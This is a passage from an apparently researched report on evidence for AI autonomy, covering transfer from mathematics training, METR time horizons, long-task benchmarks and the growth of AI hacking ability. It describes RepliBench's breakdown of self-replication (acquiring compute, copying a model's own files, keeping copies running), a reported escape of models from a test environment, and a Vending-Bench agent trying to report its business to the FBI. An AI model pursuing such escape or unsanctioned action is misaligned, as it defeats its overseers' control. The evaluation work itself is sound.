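The planning test has a large effect on the index, because dividing by a low starting score produces a large relative gain. The reinforcement learning model's index for other reasoning is about 84 when calculated from the published scores (the paper prints 79.6). Without the planning test, it falls to about 15, and the index of the model that imitated long reasoning falls to about zero. The other imitation model has the highest index, 741.5, although it barely improved at mathematics and got worse at coding and medicine. The non-reasoning index has a similar weakness. The reinforcement learning model's index drops from 29 to about 5 without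 the questions about a passage, where the model started at 10%.

The remaining gains still show transfer. The model trained with reinforcement learning gained 15 points in science and 11 in coding, though that training included no problems in either. But even a genuine gain on the planning test would have shown only that the model could answer questions about plans, since the test never required it to carry one out.

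### Mathematics training for models that can already use tools

A fairer experiment first teaches the model how to format answers and call tools, and only then trains it on mathematics. Shang, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft did this in *rStar2-Agent* (2025), using the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model. They first trained it by imitation to follow instructions, chat and use tools, but not to do difficult reasoning. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 42,000 mathematics problems. The model could write and run Python code while it worked on them, so its training included some acting as well as reasoning.

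After training on mathematics, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 3.3% to 80.6%, and its science score rose from 42.1% to 60.9%. But its score on a test of tool use fell slightly, from 63.1% to 60.8%, and its scores for following instructions and chatting hardly changed. Shang and colleagues acknowledge in the text that the model did not improve on these tasks, although the paper's abstract describes strong generalisation to tool use.

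*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports a mixed result. The study trained models to learn mathematics from textbooks and then tested them on other tasks. The full method improved their search for information and raised their scores by 4.5 points on reasoning with unfamiliar expert knowledge. But every version trained with reinforcement learning did worse than the original model at carrying out procedures, the category closest to acting.

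### Adding mathematical reasoning to an agent

In *M2A*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 recordings of coding agents at work, and it then fixed 44.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. A second copy, trained on the same recordings plus 30,000 worked mathematics solutions, fixed only 41.1%. It reasoned at greater length at each step but took fewer steps per bug, averaging 150 compared with 175 for the first agent. Training for more or fewer rounds did not help.

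A model trained for reasoning alone fixed 0.2% of the bugs. It wrote around 1,800 tokens of reasoning per step and stopped after nine steps on average. Some of that failure may again come from unfamiliarity with the format, but the result shows how little a strong reasoner can do as an agent if it tries to solve everything through reasoning.

Wang and colleagues then combined the reasoning model with the agent without further training. Both started from the same base model, so subtracting the base model's weights (its parameters) from the reasoning model's gives the changes that reasoning training made. Adding all those changes to the agent at a suitable strength raised its score to 47.6% at best, but halved the number of steps it took. A second standard merging method did almost as well, with the same drawback. Three others lowered the score, in one case to 22.0%.

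Their own method, M2A, filters the changes first. They recorded the agent's internal activity around the moments when it starts or stops thinking or calls a tool. Each record is a list of numbers, *h*. If *D* is the table of changes to one set of weights, the method finds the closest table *D′* for which

*D′h* = 0 for every recorded *h*

Adding *D′* therefore leaves the agent's response to those patterns unchanged, while the rest of the reasoning training can still affect it. The method also adjusts the strength of the changes in each layer and skips layers that reasoning training and agent training changed in different directions.

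The merged agent fixed 51.2% of the bugs and took 178 steps on average. It searched more before its first edit (25 searches instead of 20) and made fewer edits overall. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, its score rose from 73.3% to 78.8%. Better reasoning can therefore improve an agent considerably, as long as the agent still checks its environment between reasoning steps.

This is weaker evidence about mathematics than it seems. The reasoning came from a general DeepSeek reasoning model, not one trained only on mathematics. The joint training used different data, so the difference between 41.1% and 51.2% doesn't only reflect how the skills were combined. The joint training also relied on imitation, the method that did more damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Leading companies use a lot of reinforcement learning, which might avoid the conflict, but Wang and colleagues cite another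 study in which reinforcement learning on several kinds of task did not reliably help agents.

### From acting to mathematics

If reasoning and acting share one ability, training a model to act should also improve its mathematics. Two experiments from 2026 found small gains of this kind.

In *MARO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model play murder-mystery games with other agents. The characters question each other and look for clues, then vote on who the murderer is. The murderer wins if not chosen. Training on the winners' and losers' moves typically raised scores in mathematics and instruction following by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and more complicated mysteries helped more than simple ones.

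*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The model was given two possible next actions, one from an expert and one it had suggested before training, and was rewarded for picking the expert's. It had the highest average scores of the models compared on both a mathematics test and the science test GPQA, though its science score rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%. Training the model to imitate the expert's actions instead lowered its science score by almost seven points, and following that imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning on the tasks left both scores roughly where they were before training. The benefit seems to have come from practice in judging actions, since the usual ways of learning to act did not produce it.

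Gains in mathematics are also poor evidence of a shared ability, because almost any training seems to produce them. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Its logic and puzzle skills barely improved with training in anything else. The model had probably learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and any practice in reasoning helped it use that knowledge. The internet has far fewer detailed records of people carrying out month-long operations, so models may have less hidden skill of that kind for mathematics training to bring out.

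### Would a frontier model behave differently?

Most of these models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and researchers trained them on tens of thousands of problems at most. Such experiments are good at showing cause and effect because researchers can keep everything except the training the same. They also show that a model can improve enormously at mathematics without improving at using tools. However, they cannot show how much transfer occurs in a leading company's model, which is far larger and is trained on mathematics, coding and office work together.

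Larger models seem to suffer less damage. In both pairs that Huan and colleagues compared, a 32-billion-parameter model lost less on the non-reasoning tests than a 7-billion-parameter model trained in the same way. The index for other reasoning rose with size in one pair and fell in the other, so there is no clear sign that larger models transfer more.

Two larger experiments from 2026 found substantial transfer from one kind of acting to another, rather than from mathematics to acting. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model improved on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. The paper hypothesizes that the training transferred because both kinds of work require breaking a goal into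 smaller ones and keeping track of them.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. On software projects that take several hours, longer than anything in its training, it went from completing one of 20 tasks to five. The sample is small, but this is the most direct evidence here that training on shorter tasks can improve performance on longer ones. Such transfer is not guaranteed. In preliminary experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents got worse in unfamiliar environments as they improved in the ones used for training.

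Neither of the larger experiments involved training on mathematics, so they don't show how much learning to prove theorems improves a frontier model's skill as an agent. But if training on a few hundred office tasks can improve a model's software engineering, training on long projects with tools may make models more autonomous well beyond those projects. On the current evidence, a company starting such training would be a stronger reason to expect dangerous autonomy than a proof or another year of training on mathematics alone.

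## How is the ability to carry out long tasks measured?

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the *time horizon*, introduced in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and each model by the task length at which its success rate is 50%. People can picture a result in minutes or hours more easily than a test score, but they are also more likely to misread it.

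### From timed humans to a single number

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) It then gives a model the same instructions and tools and lets it attempt each task several times. A program marks each attempt pass or fail, and people review suspicious passes for cheating.

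The last step is to fit a curve to the success rates. METR uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from ten hours to twenty. The curve in METR (2026), a post on the assumptions behind the method, can be written as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2. A program finds the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

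Suppose a model succeeds on 77% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 23% at eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours. The odds of success at the three lengths are 3.3 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 3.3, so making a task four times longer divides the odds by 3.3, and doubling its length divides them by about 1.8. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Raising the odds from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1 takes about 2.3 halvings of the two-hour task length, so the model's 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

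The 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of the 50% horizon. The slope in this example (β = 0.87) is about the average in METR's original study, and real results look similar. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong forum post, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

On the same curve, the hypothetical model's 99% horizon would be under 40 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, and almost none could have a faulty description or scoring program. The 99% horizon would be more useful for an operation with many irreversible steps.

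A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty. It isn't the length of time that a model works by itself, because models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

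### A trend that kept getting steeper

METR's first results showed the best models' time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 METR replaced some tasks and added others, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at about seven months, but the recent trend became steeper. With the revised tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 was 89 days.

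The models had not changed, so the new estimates show how much the answer depends on the choice of tasks.

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | 95% range of new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
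| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The new tasks also soon became too short to measure the best models. In January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In May METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

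When a model passes most of the available tasks, few tasks are long enough to show where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends partly on results from much shorter tasks. In an example from METR, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine if it had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This is because its occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

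A handful of tasks can change an estimate just as much. The estimate for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and almost all of the drop comes from four AI research tasks on which the model did very well.

The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, since overestimating a task's time can place it among the longest. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

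The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several kinds of uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could make individual horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. But an error that grows with task length would affect the trend. For instance, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical professional.

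Doublings of the time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast early growth came from crossing this easy range, which makes the continued growth since then more impressive.

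### Why computer use lagged behind mathematics contests

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied a similar method in 2025 to nine existing benchmarks, often using estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Horizons for mathematics contests, science questions and programming were mostly between 50 minutes and a few hours, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter, at roughly two minutes. They were growing about as fast as the others but were around two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

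Much of the lag in computer use came from perception and control, not planning. OSWorld, which tests models on images of the screen, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR notes that this may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where models could read the structure of a web page as text. Mathematics contests avoid problems of perception and control because the model gets the whole question in writing and only has to produce an answer. Answers to contest problems can also be checked, so companies could train models on huge numbers of them.

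Planning ability is of limited use if a model can't carry out one of the steps. An agent that can write software for hours may fail to rent a server because it can't complete the sign-up page. Agents can often avoid using the screen by writing code, and they have improved a lot at using computers since 2025. But vision still accounted for most of the errors on *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026.

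A time horizon makes no sense for kinds of work in which longer tasks are not much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because most questions depend on a few moments of the video, whatever its length. Similarly, OpenAI's o1 did no worse on expensive jobs than on cheap ones in SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs. METR had expected price to indicate how much work a job involved and could not explain the result.

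### Where METR itself urges caution

METR's tasks are self-contained, so someone who doesn't know the project can do them from the instructions. METR therefore compares a model with a new employee or a freelancer, who may need much longer for a job than someone who knows the code. Most projects that take people months also involve working with others, but METR's original tasks included no extended exchange with a human. It is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would describe an AI that works for three years with regular advice from a manager or one that needs no manager.

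The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear goals and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on tasks with more of the untidy features of real projects. Agents also did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass its tests while being badly documented or impossible to fit into the rest of the product.

METR warns against treating the horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to a model. Some jobs are worth delegating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Even if a better model needs help half as often, its remaining mistakes may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

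### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest assessment. It describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure, and it adds much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

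The models did much worse on judgement. In one task, they had to design a new AI evaluation, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But there are still too few such tasks to calculate a reliable trend.

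This split matters for forecasts of autonomy. The week-long tasks are good evidence that models can sustain technical work towards a clear goal. But the evaluation-design task is closer to choosing the goal, and the evidence that models can do that well is much weaker.

### Research engineering, a simulated business and freelance work

Other tests drop some of the features that make METR's tasks tidy. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), also from METR, has seven AI research problems, such as making a program run faster or training a better small model on fixed hardware. People and models try to get the best score they can in a given time, rather than passing or failing. With two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored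 twice as high as the agents. The agents tried ideas quickly but gained much less than people did from extra time.

That weakness shrank quickly. METR's time horizon tasks include five of the RE-Bench problems, each with a passing score. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 passed in half its attempts or fewer. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, passed those four in 86% to 100% of its attempts. These problems are a serious test of AI research engineering, but an agent can measure its own score at any time, so it can check whether its last change helped.

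*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep acting sensibly over a long period when each step is easy. The agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, more than the one person who tried, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Agents forgot orders or believed that deliveries had come early, and some never recovered. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures were not clearly related to how full the model's working memory was, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

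The second version simulates a year and includes suppliers who try to overcharge. In February 2026 Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, while Andon Labs, which made the test, estimates that a good strategy would earn around $63,000. Several stronger models have appeared since. The test covers long-horizon planning better than most, because an early mistake can hurt sales for months. But those months pass in hours of real time, and the simulated customers and suppliers are much simpler than real ones.

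In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It found suppliers and responded to requests, but it gave too many discounts, sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. The staff were mostly playing with it, and a fraudster would push harder. A test with fixed rules can easily miss whether a model resists pressure from other people, which is part of autonomy.

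The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The original freelancers took about 29 hours and charged about $630 on average. Human judges compared each agent's finished work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Common problems were poor quality, missing parts and files that didn't open.

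At that time the best models had time horizons of several hours on METR's software tasks. If the only difference between those tasks and the projects were length, such a model should have completed far more than 2.5% of the projects. But the projects also required visual judgement, work with varied file formats and a result that was good in every respect, and an agent can write excellent code without being able to do these things. Both the models and the score have changed since 2025, so the gap between results on the two kinds of test is more informative than the 2.5% figure.

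### Tests of acquiring resources

A few evaluations directly test whether a model could keep running and spread without its developer. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, divides this ability into getting money and computing power, obtaining the model's own files, starting a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running. The researchers used simulated services for the riskier steps.

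The strongest model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of the tasks in nine groups. Models could already rent computing power from a cloud provider and write simple programs that spread. They were weaker at passing identity checks and at setting up copies that would keep running when something went wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so these results probably considerably understate what today's models can do.

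Testing each step separately shows which obstacle is still holding a model back, but it can overstate or understate what the model can do. A model that passes every separate test may still fail to connect the steps, while a model that fails only the identity checks could get past them with help from one person. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July 2026 showed that some of these skills work against real systems, but not that a model could pay for its own computing power for months while people tried to shut it down.

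### Work attempted and work delivered

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own research, on tasks that employees wanted done. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge the results.

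In November OpenAI published more detailed figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. On METR's curve, a 46% success rate at that length implies a 50% horizon of between two and three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's own tasks.

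Naam (2026) uses company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate AI. He puts the time horizon for real work, at an 80% success rate, at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. Figures extrapolated from METR's results were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively, and the gap had grown since June.

The direction of Naam's finding is convincing, and it agrees with METR's warning about untidy work. The ratios are much less reliable. METR had not measured the models he compared, so Naam predicted their horizons from a general capability score. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that are badly specified or impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect worker couldn't exceed 80%, and an AI that made a single mistake would have no 80% horizon. The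 comparison also lacks detailed data from Anthropic, whose models may be better at this work.

Counts of code written can also overstate progress. In its September post, OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but it warned that overall research progress would probably not speed up as much, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. An AI running an operation alone would have to decide what to do and check its own work, and a count of code written barely measures either ability.

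### What remains unmeasured

No published test follows an agent through months of real time in an open environment where mistakes are permanent and other people respond. Simulations can skip the waiting, but a real bank may take weeks to answer. An agent facing such delays has to keep several plans open, notice signs of failure that appear slowly, and sometimes do nothing. A task that gives a score after every attempt requires little of this.

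Long tests that involve opponents are almost as scarce. Vending-Bench has dishonest suppliers, but none of them investigates the agent or tries to close its business. Hiding an operation is also a different skill from completing one, since an agent may do excellent work for a week while leaving records that would expose it on the first day.

Evaluators also know little about whether agents can get what they need without help. Most tests supply the computing power, accounts and instructions, and measure what the agent does with them. *RepliBench* covers several ways of acquiring resources, but as separate tasks and partly in simulation. Evaluators can't, for legal and ethical reasons, release a model to earn money from unsuspecting people and see how long it can keep operating.

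Extending the time horizon to months would also be difficult because human timings would take so long to collect. A working month is about 167 hours. Timing one person on each of the 300 month-long tasks that METR would want for measuring 99% reliability would take some 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Evaluators will therefore depend on estimated human times for these tasks, where the results matter most.

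Evaluators could run a few long trials without trying to produce a precise horizon. But companies release better models every few months, so the results of a live six-month trial would describe a model that its developer had already replaced.

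## Did general progress lead to hacking ability?

Hacking has the best-documented history of any dangerous capability, so we can check which earlier measurements would have been useful warnings. Hacking ability seems to have come mostly from general progress in coding and reasoning. Earlier measurements showed that it was improving quickly but gave little warning of how far it would jump in April 2026.

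An attacker needs to find a *vulnerability*, a software flaw that someone could abuse, and then write an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. Models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them.

### From beginner exercises to Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025.

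Progress was much faster in 2025. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, solved 35.9% of the hacking challenges in Cybench when given ten attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% in the autumn. In the summer of 2025, teams in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used language models to search millions of lines of code. They found flaws that the organisers had planted and some real ones that nobody had known about.

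In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). But it could exploit hardly any of them. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Mythos Preview also produced 181 working exploits for the Firefox flaws. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working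 one by morning.

Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave more than 50 organisations access so they could secure their software. In June it released a new model in two versions. It blocked high-risk work such as hacking in the public version, Fable 5, but not in the restricted version, Mythos 5. Hacking ability was already spreading by then. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model from June that anyone can download, trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months. In October Anthropic widened access for security professionals it had vetted.

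### How large was the jump?

Mythos Preview's 181 exploits were less varied than that number might suggest, because almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), Mythos Preview could exploit four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one.

Even so, the improvement in writing exploits was real. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

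It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so much of the rise could have come from people searching harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had already examined with other AI tools.

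Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's examples are typical without knowing the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. If a model produces thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them.

### Did Anthropic train the model to hack?

In October 2025 Anthropic described the hacking skills of Claude models before Sonnet 4.5 as "byproducts" of building generally useful assistants. For Sonnet 4.5, however, it assigned a small team to make the model better at finding and patching flaws. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as writing advanced exploits.

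Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking skills, and that these emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the restricted release, gives the same explanation. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further, saying that Anthropic didn't train the model on any security-related tasks.

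Anthropic's wording leaves open whether Mythos Preview benefited from the defensive training developed for Sonnet 4.5. That training could also have helped with attacks, since Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. The claim that hacking ability came from general progress is therefore more convincing for writing exploits, which Anthropic had avoided teaching, than for finding flaws.

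In the same month, GPT-5.5, a different company's model, made one of the largest jumps AISI had seen. This is further evidence for general progress, but it isn't decisive, because two companies competing for the same customers could also have trained for security work at the same time.

### A trend that two models broke

AISI measures time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software, but at a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the revised one.

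Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. If that had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached about 40 minutes by April 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

Six tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon precisely, and AISI had few human timings for them. It also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI doesn't know whether the two models' results are the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

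AISI also tests models on simulated attacks against company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the same model finished it in six of ten, and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. Evaluators who test only one version of a model can therefore miss a substantial improvement. Neither network had active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so these results don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

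### Which measurements gave warning?

A measurement is useful as a warning only if it changes before the dangerous capability appears. The table compares Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, released two months later. The coding and mathematics scores come from *Claude Mythos Preview* (Bennett, 2026), and the last row comes from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

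| Test | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench) | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| US mathematical olympiad, 2026 | 42.3% | 97.6% |
| Triggering known flaws (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Average steps completed in AISI's 32-step attack | 16 | 22 |
| Exploits completed for 898 known flaws (ExploitGym) | 15 | 157 |

Coding and mathematics improved at the same time as hacking, as we would expect from general progress, but too late to serve as a warning. The best Claude model had already scored 80.9% at fixing bugs in November 2025, and that score did not improve over the winter. Mathematics was a poor guide to the ability to find security flaws in particular, since Opus 4.6 found 500 of them despite a mediocre olympiad score.

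General capability scores also gave outsiders no early warning. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index and found that its models were improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the recent period begins. *Over eight months of progress in two* treats this acceleration as more worrying than the hacking itself. But the acceleration appeared with Mythos Preview, so outsiders learned of it on the same day as the exploits. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since February 24 and could have acted on the acceleration six weeks sooner.

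**Time horizons for software** gave the best general warning of how fast hacking ability would grow. AISI calculates from METR's data that these had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for hacking. Someone with no hacking data could have used METR's trend to predict rapid progress in hacking, but not the April jump. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortens the doubling time only to 4.0 months, although METR's tasks were too short to measure the model properly.

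Security benchmarks were the clearest warning in 2025, but they stopped working just before they were most needed. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it, so Cybench couldn't show how much further the model had advanced. CyberGym was still informative, but it mainly tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw, which is much easier than exploiting it. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public test of exploits was hard enough for Mythos Preview when the model came out.

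Tests that give credit for partial progress would have provided a better warning. An exploit takes several dependent steps, so steady improvement at each one can look like a sudden jump in the ability to complete exploits. If a model has a 30% chance of success at each of five steps, it completes the whole exploit 0.2% of the time. With an 80% chance at each step, it completes the exploit 33% of the time.

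ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, divides the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 stages. Mythos Preview reached the final stage for 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model reached it under the standard conditions. But Opus 4.6 had already got past the early stages where its predecessors stopped. The test appeared only after Mythos Preview had been announced. If it had existed in February, it would have shown models advancing towards complete exploits while the number of complete exploits was still near zero.

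### When mathematics became code-breaking

In *cryptanalysis*, the kind of hacking that looks for weaknesses in the mathematical methods that keep data secret or prove who sent a message, mathematical ability is itself the dangerous skill. HAWK was a proposed standard for digital signatures, designed to remain secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview found in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

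The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, it reduces the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which removes much of its appeal. Leiden University, which helped to develop HAWK, also reports the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no real system was at risk.

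The person working with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management, such as keeping track of ideas. Anthropic says that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier.

Mathematical results were a relevant sign here, because a model that can find a new proof can use much the same reasoning to find a weakness in a cipher. But they gave little time to prepare, since OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May and Anthropic sent its attack on HAWK to the scheme's designers in June.

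### Why other skills may not follow

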